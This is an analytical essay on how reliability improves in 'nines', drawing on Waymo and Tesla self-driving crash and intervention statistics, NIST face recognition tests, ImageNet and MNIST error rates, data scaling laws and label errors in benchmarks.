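Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that US regulators require from every company running automated cars. The human figures come from police records in the counties where Waymo operates and cover passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. Waymo weights the human data toward the areas where its cars drive most, then raises the human injury rate because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls finding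 the right human baseline the tricky part. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than that.

The human crash rate also varies much more from city to city than Waymo's does. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo has between 0.52 and 0.86 in every city compared. The reduction relative to human drivers ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

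Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reached a similar result by another method. They read the reports of driverless companies' crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and excluded the 78% they judged too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. That left Waymo with 64 crashes in 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. In San Francisco Waymo's rate was only 35% lower, and in Austin it was 3% higher, though the Austin figure is based on just two crashes.

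Teoh and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it may still be worse than a careful driver. The results also may not apply to new cities or other companies. Waymo responds to the first point that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes are down by just as much as injuries.

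Airbag crashes also give a rough idea of how quickly the cars are improving. Waymo's safety page includes an example with 34 such crashes in 71.1 million miles, a total Waymo reached in early 2025. The current figures imply 80 in 271.3 million miles, so there were 46 in the next 200 million. The rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles, about a third of a nine. The midpoints of these two stretches of driving are about 15 months apart, so the pace is around four years per nine, although counts this small are consistent with anything from two and a half to ten years.

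To get there, the fleet had to drive nearly four times as far in total. Under Duane's growth model, which hardware testers use, the two totals fit a power law with a ≈ 0.36, so each nine would take about 600 times as much driving. Two points can't establish a curve, and changes in the mix of cities or vehicles may explain part of the fall. But each further improvement appears to require more miles, an increase hidden by very fast growth in mileage.

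Other people cause many of Waymo's remaining crashes. About half of its injury crashes are now front-to-rear collisions, which are only 48% rarer than for human drivers, while injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% rarer. In 13 of the 15 two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes in the insurance institute's data, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. If Waymo eliminated every injury crash except the front-to-rear ones, it would gain only a third of a nine. Waymo can prevent some of those too by driving better, for example by braking more gently, but it can't gain the next nine just by fixing its own mistakes.

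### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as people when it comes to deaths. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet can claim to match it with 95% confidence after

3 / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. RAND pointed out that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years.

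Waymo must have passed that distance within days of its June count. Quartz (2026) put its total at over 220 million miles in March, which implies nearly 4 million miles a week. However, that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human death rate also includes such crashes. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

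Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately, and includes them with serious injuries. That category is also small, as Waymo's figures imply three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Those counts are consistent with a true reduction of 85% to 99%.

RAND's figure also applies only to a car that stays the same throughout the test. Waymo's total combines every version of its software and hardware since 2020, and the older versions were probably less safe. To measure its death rate to within 20%, a company would have to record nearly 100 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, that would take 42 years.

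### Failures that don't cause crashes

A driverless car can fail badly without hitting anything. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, thevergetoday reports. Incidents like this rarely appear in the crash data. The data also come only from city streets that Waymo has already mapped, in places with little snow.

The figures exclude freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them to draw conclusions. Freeways have also caused the company the most trouble this year. On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. For the second time in 2026, it paused driverless freeway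 rides nationwide, but it kept running on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

The miles that led to the ban would count as perfect in the crash statistics. The episode also resembles the common-cause failures that limited AT&T's duplicated processors. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, but Waymo's cars share their software, so a situation that confuses one is likely to confuse the next one to arrive. A low average failure rate gives little protection against such repeated failures.

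Waymo also still relies on people. When a car is unsure what to do, it can contact a remote assistant, who might tell it which lane to take or suggest a path. Karpathy told Patel that "we haven't actually removed the person", only moved them out of sight, though he admitted he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Waymo says that the assistants provide information while the car does the driving, and that an outside audit found the arrangement in line with industry practice.

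Asking a person for help is an easy way to add nines if the car can detect the situations it can't handle. Suppose a car can handle 99.9% of situations alone, and detects 99% of the others in time to stop and ask. It then mishandles one situation in 100,000, so asking has added two nines without any improvement in its driving. Those nines count if failure means hurting a passenger, but not if it means needing human help. A company trying to eliminate labour costs would use the second definition, since ten times as many cars asking at the same rate need ten times as many assistants. Asking also doesn't help when the car fails to detect that it has misjudged a situation, as may have happened with the cars that drove into the construction closure.

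### Why it took so long

Karpathy attributes the delay to reliability. The obvious alternative explanations are regulation, caution and cost, each of which can be roughly checked against the record.

Regulation seems to explain little of the delay before 2022. Arizona had few rules for driverless cars, yet Waymo took about three years to get from its first driverless tests there to a service open to everyone. In California, Waymo had a permit to test without drivers from 2018 but had reported no driverless miles by the end of the 2021 filing year. State approval mattered more for the business. IDTechEx notes that Waymo got permission to charge for rides in California only in February 2022. The 2026 freeway ban is also regulation, but it was a response to a failure.

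Caution is harder to separate from reliability, because a company that doesn't know its failure rate has good reason to wait. The companies that waited less did worse. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise drove over 2 million miles without drivers in California in the 2023 filing year, nearly twice as many as Waymo, before the dragging incident. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to shut down both programmes. When a single crash can end a company's programme, gathering the evidence it needs before removing the driver is part of what reliability requires, even if the car is already good enough.

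Cost was probably the most important factor in Waymo's progress after 2020. In 2018 Waymo made agreements with Jaguar and Chrysler for up to 82,000 vehicles, but in August 2025 it had only about 2,000 in commercial service. Karpathy says the fleet was small because the cars were uneconomical once sensors, maintenance and past investment were included. He doesn't count self-driving as finished until it is so widespread that people no longer need a driver's licence, and by that definition cost is as much of an obstacle as safety.

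So reliability, including the difficulty of proving it, seems to be the main reason six years passed between Karpathy's ride and the public service in Phoenix. It explains less of the slow growth that followed, because Waymo was already running without drivers there and could have added cars if they had covered their costs. The limits on growth now seem to be loosening. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, and they drove more than 220 million in the next 18 months.

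## Tesla's Full Self-Driving: promised dates and measured progress

Waymo gained its nines with a small fleet of expensive cars on streets it had mapped. Tesla instead sells ordinary cars with cameras, charges owners for software called Full Self-Driving (FSD) that drives while they watch, and uses data from their trips to improve it. The company plans for the software to eventually gain enough nines that the driver can stop watching. Karpathy formed his rule while working on this software, so Tesla ought to be the best test of that rule, but it publishes very little about how often the software fails.

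### The promised dates

In December 2015, Tesla said the last few nines of reliability were vastly harder than the first two. Musk has since given a target of no injury on 99.999999% of city miles. That is eight nines, or one injury in 100 million miles, which would make injuries about as rare as deaths are on American roads today. Waymo's cars have an injury crash about every 1.5 million miles, so they are 1.8 nines short of Musk's target.

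Musk nevertheless kept predicting that Tesla would soon achieve full self-driving. The table draws mainly on two collections of his forecasts, CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* and The Next Web's *Musk says the ‘acid test’ for Tesla’s self-driving is sleeping*. The last row, a forecast by Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, comes from Lambert (2026), *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*.

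| Date of forecast | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2016 | Owners can summon their car from across the country, and it charges itself on the way | Early 2018 | Still impossible |
| 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from coast to coast, including charging | End of 2017 | Apparently achieved about eight years late, with people doing the charging |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | About 1,300 in December 2026 |
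| April 2025 | Owners can sleep while the car drives, in many US cities | End of 2025 | Missed |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to about half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed; staff were still riding in the Austin cars |
| April 2026 | Owners' cars drive unsupervised | End of 2026 at the earliest | Postponed in October |
| October 2026 | Owners' cars drive unsupervised, as part of Tesla's robotaxi fleet | Second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

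Almost 11 years passed between the first forecast and the last, and the promised date moved back by more than nine years, or about ten months per year. The 2016 forecast was for a car that could come from anywhere in the country, but the version promised for 2027 would work only where Tesla already runs robotaxis.

### Two or three nines in five years

Karpathy told Patel that his team at Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years. That is about 20 months per nine if it was three and 30 if it was two, or 0.4 to 0.6 of a nine per year. Anyone who expected to finish within a year must have thought that the software was already most of the way through its last nine, or that progress was about to speed up.

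But Karpathy was recalling this pace from memory, and hesitantly, adding "I don't know what it is" straight afterwards. He didn't say what counted as a failure, or whether he was counting per mile or per trip. What the software had to do also changed while he was at Tesla, from mostly keeping a car in its lane on highways to attempting whole trips through cities.

He also spoke of "nines of iteration", which suggests that he may have been counting rounds of work that each felt like a big improvement. If so, the work per nine is constant by definition, because each major round counts as one nine.

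### Miles between interventions

The closest thing to a failure rate for FSD is the distance driven between critical interventions, in which a driver takes over to prevent something dangerous. Tesla is in the best position to count these interventions but doesn't publish the rate for each software version.

California's disengagement reports are also little help in measuring FSD's progress. For 2016, Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles, or about one every three miles, while Waymo averaged one every 5,128 miles. In most later years Tesla reported no autonomous test miles, because FSD legally counts as driver assistance and is exempt from reporting.

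The remaining source of data is the owners, some of whom log their drives on a crowd-sourced website, the FSD Community Tracker. These volunteers are probably keener on Tesla than most owners. They choose where to use the software, and each decides which takeovers were critical. The bias can also change over time, because drivers who have come to trust the software will wait longer before taking over. Interventions can therefore become rarer even if the software stays the same.

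The average distance between interventions depends heavily on which interventions are counted. The Next Web puts it at around 25 miles for interventions of any kind, while estimates from the news site Electrek imply about 2,000 miles for critical ones just before the latest version. The second figure is 80 times the first, a difference of 1.9 nines, which is nearly as much as Karpathy's team gained in five years by his lower estimate.

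The longest confirmed run went from coast to coast and covered 2,833 miles. A car that averages 2,000 miles per critical intervention has about a 24% chance of driving that far without one, so a handful of attempts would probably have been enough to succeed once, much as with Google's 100-mile routes in 2010. The coast-to-coast drive Musk promised for 2017 therefore needs only about 3.3 nines of reliability per mile.

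Tesla prefers to publish collision figures. According to The Next Web, its safety page lists one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD in use, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Safety researchers object that Tesla counts crashes differently from the government data it uses for comparison. A bigger problem is that these figures measure the software and a supervising driver together. If critical interventions happen every 2,000 miles and major collisions every 5.3 million, then only one dangerous moment in 2,650 ends in a major collision. Some of the others would have ended harmlessly anyway, but the driver may be supplying up to 3.4 of the pair's 6.7 nines, which a robotaxi would have to achieve without a driver.

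### Version 12 and version 15

In early 2024, version 12 of FSD replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a single neural network trained on video. If each further nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, this change should not have affected the pace of progress, so a sudden improvement would be evidence that later nines take less work.

Nobody outside Tesla has comparable failure rates from before and after the switch. The available figures are three miles per disengagement in late 2016 and about 2,000 per critical intervention in late 2026. That is a gain of 2.8 nines, or about 43 months per nine, which is slower than Karpathy's pace. If he was counting the same kind of failure, his five years account for at least two of the 2.8 nines, leaving at most 0.8 for all the other years, including version 12, which would rule out a big jump. However,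 the 2016 figure includes disengagements that weren't critical, which exaggerates the progress. It also comes from a few test cars, whereas owners now use FSD all over the country, which makes the progress look smaller than it is.

The best evidence for a jump in reliability is indirect. Tesla sold FSD for more than seven years without offering a driverless ride, then offered some in Austin 22 months after version 12.3. But those rides covered only one part of Texas, and Tesla seems to have been cautious about the new software. The Next Web notes that the company renamed the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" the same month it released version 12.3.3.

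Version 15 could be a better test. Tesla sent it to a first group of customers on November 21, 2026, and planned a wider release for December, according to *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026). It has a new component for interpreting camera images, trained on millions of internet videos, and Tesla says this makes critical interventions 25 times rarer. That would be a gain of 1.4 nines about a year after version 14. At Karpathy's pace, the same gain would take 28 to 42 months, so if the claim is right, the time needed to gain a nine has fallen sharply. Such a gain would also support Patel's view that developers can now get much of a car's perception from general-purpose training.

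But Tesla gave no starting figure, as Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. Faisal cites Electrek's estimate that the new rate would be one critical intervention in roughly 50,000 miles. Nedelea describes an early tester's 25-minute drive, which is as little evidence of reliability as Karpathy's faultless ride around Palo Alto. By the rule of three, demonstrating the new rate takes 150,000 miles without a critical intervention. A thousand customers each driving 30 miles a day would cover that distance in five days, so Tesla could quickly show whether it had reached the new rate if it published the results.

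### The robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service gives some idea of how FSD performs without a driver. It began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a Tesla employee on board as a monitor, and the company started removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. Expansion was slow at first. In late May Tesla had 42 vehicles authorized for driverless use in Texas, compared with Waymo's 577, and The Next Web reported that Tesla was putting off faster growth until FSD version 15. By August the Austin fleet seemed to be running entirely without monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

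On September 3 Tesla began carrying passengers there in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. The next day the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, said it was evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). At the end of November 1,107 Cybercabs were registered in Texas, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). A crowd-sourced tracker puts the whole robotaxi fleet, including Model Ys, at more than 1,300.

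The service covered six metropolitan areas by October. Lambert describes most of the zones as small parts of their cities, where the cars keep to low-speed routes and largely stay off highways. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car still has a safety driver. Lambert says this is because Tesla doesn't want to give California the data the state requires from driverless services.

Tesla must report crashes to NHTSA. In July it announced 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). But *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts nine driverless crashes in NHTSA's files for May to July, and 24 by the end of September. The next table compares the crash count with the mileage Tesla has announced. The million-mile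 figure comes from *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026).

| Period in 2026 | Unsupervised miles | Driverless crashes | Miles per crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To late July | 380,000 | 9 | 42,000 |
| August | about 620,000 | 9 | 69,000 |
| September | just under 1 million | 6 | about 160,000 |

The monthly crash count tripled in August, which Motorhead calls a surge, but mileage grew faster, so crashes per mile fell. The counts are small enough that chance could explain much of the improvement, and late reports may still raise the September figure. Over the whole period, the cars crashed about once every 83,000 miles. Up to February 2026, while most of the cars still had monitors, they crashed once every 57,000 miles, so removing the monitors does not seem to have made crashes more frequent.

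Many of these crashes were trivial. The robotaxi reports include contact with an SUV at 0.4 miles an hour and with a pothole at 5 (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). At least one driverless crash sent somebody to hospital. If that was the only injury crash, the rate was about one in 2 million miles. Over that distance, drivers in Waymo's cities would have had seven or eight injury crashes, and Waymo's own cars one or two. That contradicts Motorhead's title, but it is weak evidence that Tesla has caught up with Waymo, because Tesla's cars keep to easier routes and a single event is compatible with anything from one injury crash in 360,000 miles to one in tens of millions.

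Remote operators also do some of the driving. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was steering the car, and in four of them the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describes anything similar. Takeovers that go well don't produce a crash report, so every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports necessarily ended in a collision, as Loynds mentions. It would be much more useful to know how often Tesla's operators take over.

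On December 2 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether the total included supervised miles. It probably did, because the unsupervised total was just under 2 million at the end of September. For unsupervised miles alone to reach 10 million, weekly mileage would have had to grow by at least 20% every week for two months. CleanTechnica published a comment from a reader who had expected such an announcement, with most of the miles coming from about 500 Bay Area cars with human drivers.

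### Does Tesla's approach scale better?

Karpathy told Patel that Waymo got an early start because it could pack its cars with sensors, but that Tesla's strategy is more scalable and the industry will end up looking more like Tesla. Tesla's fleet has grown about a hundredfold in 18 months, which supports his view. Kothari points out that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles.

Tesla's advantage in data is larger still. Its customers had driven 10 billion miles with FSD by May 2026, about 37 times Waymo's driverless total. But Waymo removed its drivers years earlier and on harder streets. Tesla has needed far more miles of data than Waymo for each nine of reliability. Each nine may still have cost Tesla less money, since its customers bought the cars and paid for the software. Cheap cars don't by themselves make the software more reliable, but they do make it easier to expand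 a service that is already reliable enough. Expansion was Waymo's main difficulty after 2020.

The other reading is that Tesla underestimated the long tail. The missed dates fit that, but Musk also had a commercial reason to promise early dates while selling the software for up to $15,000. Stronger evidence is that Tesla confined the robotaxis to small zones and easy routes, and kept people on hand to drive them remotely. In April 2026 Musk also admitted that Hardware 3, the computer in roughly four million Teslas, can't support unsupervised driving, so further work on the software won't be enough for those cars.

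Both readings could be right, since Tesla could scale quickly inside its zones and still take much longer to drive everywhere. Suppose the version 15 claim is true and one in ten critical interventions prevents an injury. Without a driver, the software would then injure someone about every 500,000 miles on the roads where owners use it. It would need another half a nine to match Waymo's rate on city streets. At Karpathy's pace, that would take 10 to 14 months, and reaching Musk's target of eight nines would take four to six years.

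## Image and face recognition

Image recognition has better records than self-driving. Researchers have scored successive programs on the same pictures, while Tesla and Waymo decide which failures to publish and their cars face different roads every year. We can therefore calculate how long each nine took in image recognition, and the time ranges from under four years to nearly thirty. It fell sharply when neural networks replaced older methods, then rose again on some tests, partly because the answer keys contain mistakes.

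### Error rates on three tests

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, with 10,000 set aside for testing. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, which programs sorted into 1,000 categories in a yearly competition from 2010 to 2017. The competition's top-5 score counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the program's five best guesses.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition programs. Each program gets a photo of a person and searches a database, usually of police mugshots, for another photo of the same person. NIST doesn't share the main sets of photos with developers, so they can't train their programs on them (NIST, 2020).

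NIST scores these searches in two ways. For police investigations, where a human looks through the candidates, a search counts as a miss if the right person isn't first in the program's list. For automatic use, it also counts as a miss if the right person's score doesn't exceed a threshold, which NIST sets so that only one in 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database brings up a false match.

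*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) gives the face recognition figures for 2013 and 2018, both for a database of 1.6 million people. The 2023 figure comes from *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a summary of NIST's results by the developer Neurotechnology, and the 2024 figure from ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The MNIST figures are the best results of Yann LeCun and colleagues in 1998, Dan Cireșan and colleagues in 2012, and Sanghyeon An and colleagues in 2020. The ImageNet figures are the competition winners' results up to 2017 and the result of Google's Meta Pseudo Labels model after that.

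| Test | Error at start | Error at end | Years per nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.7% (1998) | 0.23% (2012) | 29 |
| MNIST | 0.23% (2012) | 0.09% (2020) | 20 |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 28.2% (2010) | 25.8% (2011) | 26 |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 25.8% (2011) | 3.6% (2015) | 4.7 |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 3.6% (2015) | 2.3% (2017) | 10 |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 2.3% (2017) | 1.2% (2021) | 15 |
| NIST, right person not first | 4.1% (Oct 2013) | 0.23% (June 2018) | 3.7 |
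| NIST, right person not first | 0.23% (June 2018) | 0.08% (March 2023) | 10 |
| NIST, strict threshold | 9.7% (Oct 2013) | 1.6% (June 2018) | 6.0 |
| NIST, strict threshold | 1.6% (June 2018) | 0.15% (July 2024) | 5.9 or less |

MNIST was already an easy test when the series began. In LeCun's 1998 comparison, a simple linear method misread 12% of the digits, and his best networks were 1.2 nines better. The next 0.9 of a nine took 22 years. Probably few people worked hard on digits for most of that time, so the slow pace is weak evidence of how much effort a nine took.

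ImageNet shows the effect of a new method more clearly. In 2012 a neural network won with an error rate of 15.3%, down from 25.8% for the previous year's winner. This was a gain of 0.2 of a nine, more than five times the gain of the year before. The pace stayed high for three years and then fell by more than half.

### A twentyfold fall in missed faces

In 2018 NIST announced that face recognition software had become 20 times better at searching a database between 2014 and 2018. Those are the years of its reports, but the programs date from October 2013 and June 2018, four years and eight months apart. In that time the best program's miss rate fell by a factor of 18, or 1.25 nines. If a miss means the right person isn't among the first 20 candidates, the rate fell from 2.9% to 0.15%, a factor of 19.

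A nine every 3.7 years is an unremarkable pace, about the same as the fall in Waymo's disengagement rate from 2015 to 2020. Face recognition is a possible counterexample to Karpathy's rule because its progress sped up. Between 2010 and 2013, according to Grother and colleagues, the leading developer, NEC, cut its misses by about 30%, and the other active developers cut theirs by around 10%. At NEC's rate, a nine takes about 19 years. Developers then replaced their old algorithms with deep convolutional neural networks and gained nines five times as fast.

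That record fits better with each nine taking less work than the last, because equal work per nine would mean the industry had also started working about five times as hard. By June 2018, at least 28 developers had programs more accurate than the best one of 2013, so the new method was evidently not hard to copy once someone had shown it worked. Kelly's point that each nine needs a new invention also holds. LeCun had been using convolutional networks to read digits since before 1998, but they took more than 15 years to become the dominant method in face recognition.

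But the amount of data needed for each nine may have risen steeply. Grother and colleagues write that the first face recognition networks learned from pictures of roughly 10,000 people, and later ones from pictures of roughly 10 million. If that thousandfold increase produced the whole gain of 1.25 nines, each nine took about 250 times as many people as the one before. This estimate is crude because the two figures describe published research, the companies in NIST's test may have used different amounts, and part of the gain came from the networks themselves. Still, it shows how nines can arrive faster even as each one requires far more data than the last.

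By the investigators' measure, the pace then slowed from 3.7 years per nine to about 10, though the answer depends on which misses are counted. In a larger database of 12 million people, the best programs had a miss rate of just under 0.2% in 2018 when they could compare all of each person's earlier photos. The rate was near 0.1% in NIST's 2019 update and 0.10% in March 2023, so it hardly improved for more than three years. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* describes the gains in NIST's February 2023 report as incremental.

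Under the strict threshold, progress did not slow. NEC's miss rate of 0.15% in July 2024 implies 5.9 years per nine since 2018 if it refers to the database of 1.6 million, almost exactly the earlier pace. If it refers to the database of 12 million, where the best program in 2018 missed 10.7%, the time per nine was only 3.3 years. Programs had much more room to improve under this threshold because they could usually find the right person but often scored the match too low to pass. In 2018 Grother and colleagues estimated that at least 10% of images needed a human to judge the match, and NIST's 2019 update lowered this to at least 5%.

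In July 2025 NIST paused its face tests for several weeks to upgrade its computers and add new datasets, as reported in Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. Scores from before and after the pause may not be comparable.

In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including the one with 12 million people. Its new entry made more than 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa photos to pictures taken at border crossings. That is a gain of at least 0.22 of a nine, or about four and a half years per nine if the two entries were a year apart. A company naturally picks its best improvement for a press release, so the typical pace was probably slower.

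*NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that the accuracy gaps between developers are narrowing. A month later, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American company, rose sharply in the rankings (Singal, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*, 2026). As in 2018, catching up with the leaders seems much easier than getting ahead of them.

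### What a nine costs in data

None of these records includes the effort behind each nine. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured one kind of effort directly in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained neural networks on larger and larger portions of the same data and recorded the error each time. For ImageNet, they went from one picture per category up to 800, and at each step they searched for the network size that did best.

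With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the networks did little better than guessing. Beyond that, the error followed a power law in the number of training pictures, so each further nine requires 10^(1/a) times as many pictures, where a is the exponent. An exponent of 0.3, for example, gives 10^3.33, or about 2,000. The next table applies this formula to the exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured.

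| Task | Exponent a | Data needed for one more nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, right category among five guesses | 0.488 | 110 times as much |
| ImageNet, first guess right | 0.309 | 1,700 times as much |
| Speech recognition, per character | 0.299 | 2,200 times as much |
| German-to-English translation, per word or part of a word | 0.128 | 65 million times as much |

The first two rows describe the same kind of network and the same pictures, and differ only in how they define failure. Starting from 800 pictures in each of 1,000 categories, another nine would take about 90 million pictures if the network gets five guesses, and 1.4 billion, about fifteen times as many, if only its first guess counts.

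The computation needed for training rises even faster than the amount of data, because more data calls for bigger networks. Hestness and colleagues found that the best network size for ImageNet grew as the 0.573 power of the amount of data. If training computation is proportional to the number of pictures times the size of the network, one more nine of accuracy for the first guess takes about 120,000 times as much computation.

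These are extrapolations. Between 25 and 800 pictures per category, the data grows by a factor of 32, but the first-guess error falls by a factor of only 2.9, less than half a nine. That range is too short to be sure that the curve stays straight for another whole nine. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) offers some support, listing several later computer vision studies that also found power laws, though in one of them the curve bends where data is scarce.

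Hestness and colleagues found that improved network designs lowered the error at every amount of data but did not change the exponent. A design that halves the ImageNet error is worth about nine times as much data, but the next nine still takes 1,700 times the data. This would explain a burst of rapid progress after a new method followed by a slower pace, which is roughly what happened on ImageNet and in NIST's investigators' measure.

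The exponent may not be fixed, though. *Power-law Scaling to Assist with Key Challenges in Artificial Intelligence* (Meir, Sardi and colleagues, 2022) reports a power law for handwritten digits too, with an exponent that grew with the number of hidden layers when the network saw each example only once. With an exponent of 0.3, each further nine takes about 2,000 times as much data, while with an exponent of 0.5 it takes 100 times as much. Digits are much easier to recognize than photographs, so it is hard to say how well this result applies to photographs.

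### Mistakes in the answer key

A flawless program would still lose points on most of these tests because some of the official answers are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular datasets. They had paid workers check every flagged example in eight of the datasets and a small random sample of them in the two largest. Five workers reviewed each example, and a label counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with it.

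The workers confirmed about half of the flagged cases they saw. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, and the true figure is probably higher because nobody checked the examples the algorithm didn't flag. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10 (a set of small pictures), 5.83% for ImageNet's validation set (which researchers commonly use as a test) and 10.12% for QuickDraw (a collection of sketches).

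When errors are rare, the measured error is roughly the true error plus the share of wrong labels, which is 0.15% for MNIST. Suppose a program's true error on MNIST falls from 1% to 0.1% and then to 0.01%. The measured error falls from 1.15% to 0.25% and then to 0.16%. The first added nine looks like two-thirds of a nine and the second like a fifth, so a team making steady progress would appear to have nearly stopped improving.

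Something like this may have happened in NIST's test. In 2018 the best program failed to put the right person among its first 50 candidates in only 0.06% of searches, which Grother and colleagues note is close to the rate of clerical errors in the labels. If 0.06% of searches had wrong labels in both years, the true miss rate for the first-ranked candidate fell from 0.17% in 2018 to 0.02% in 2023, and each nine would have taken five years instead of ten. Some of that 0.06% were probably real misses, in which case fewer labels were wrong and the true figure is between five and ten years. So part of the slowdown is real, but perhaps not most of it.

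A program can also score better than the floor by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels. An's MNIST result of 0.09% means nine errors in 10,000 digits. Northcutt and colleagues count 15 wrong labels in that test, so the program must have agreed with at least six of them. On ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and did worse on the mislabelled pictures once the labels were corrected. But the ranking of models on the whole test stayed the same.

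Some of the ImageNet "errors" are disagreements. Of the 2,916 labels that failed the check, the workers preferred a different category for 1,428. They thought both categories applied for another 597, and for the rest they rejected both or couldn't agree. Many of these cases don't count as errors under top-5 scoring, which is how the top-5 error rate could fall well below 5.83%.

MNIST and ImageNet have therefore more or less stopped working as measures of reliability. Another nine on MNIST would leave about one error in 10,000 digits. Another nine on ImageNet's top-5 score would leave about 60 errors among 50,000 pictures, far fewer than the doubtful labels. Today's programs may well have reached that level, but these tests can't measure it.

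### New pictures from the same source

Even with correct labels, a score applies only to a particular set of pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photos uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and gave workers the original instructions for choosing among them. If the scores measured a general ability, existing programs should have done about as well on the new pictures.

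Every model did worse, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72% when only its first guess counted, and from 96% to 90% when any of its top five guesses could count. The second drop is a loss of 0.4 of a nine, and Recht and colleagues point out that it cancels about five years of progress.

The programs' rankings barely changed on the new test pictures, and the better programs lost fewer points. If researchers had tuned their programs to the old pictures over the years, the rankings should have changed and the newest programs should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the programs scored almost exactly as they had on the original test.

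The comparison looks less favourable in nines. On CIFAR-10, the error rate of an older kind of program without a convolutional network rose from 14.4% to 26.9%, a loss of 0.27 of a nine. The best program's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, a loss of 0.45. The best program lost fewer percentage points but more nines because it had so few errors to begin with. It led the older program by 0.95 of a nine on the old pictures and 0.78 on the new ones. Most of the progress carried over to the new pictures, but the old test overstated how many nines a program would achieve on very similar pictures, and the gap grew as programs improved.

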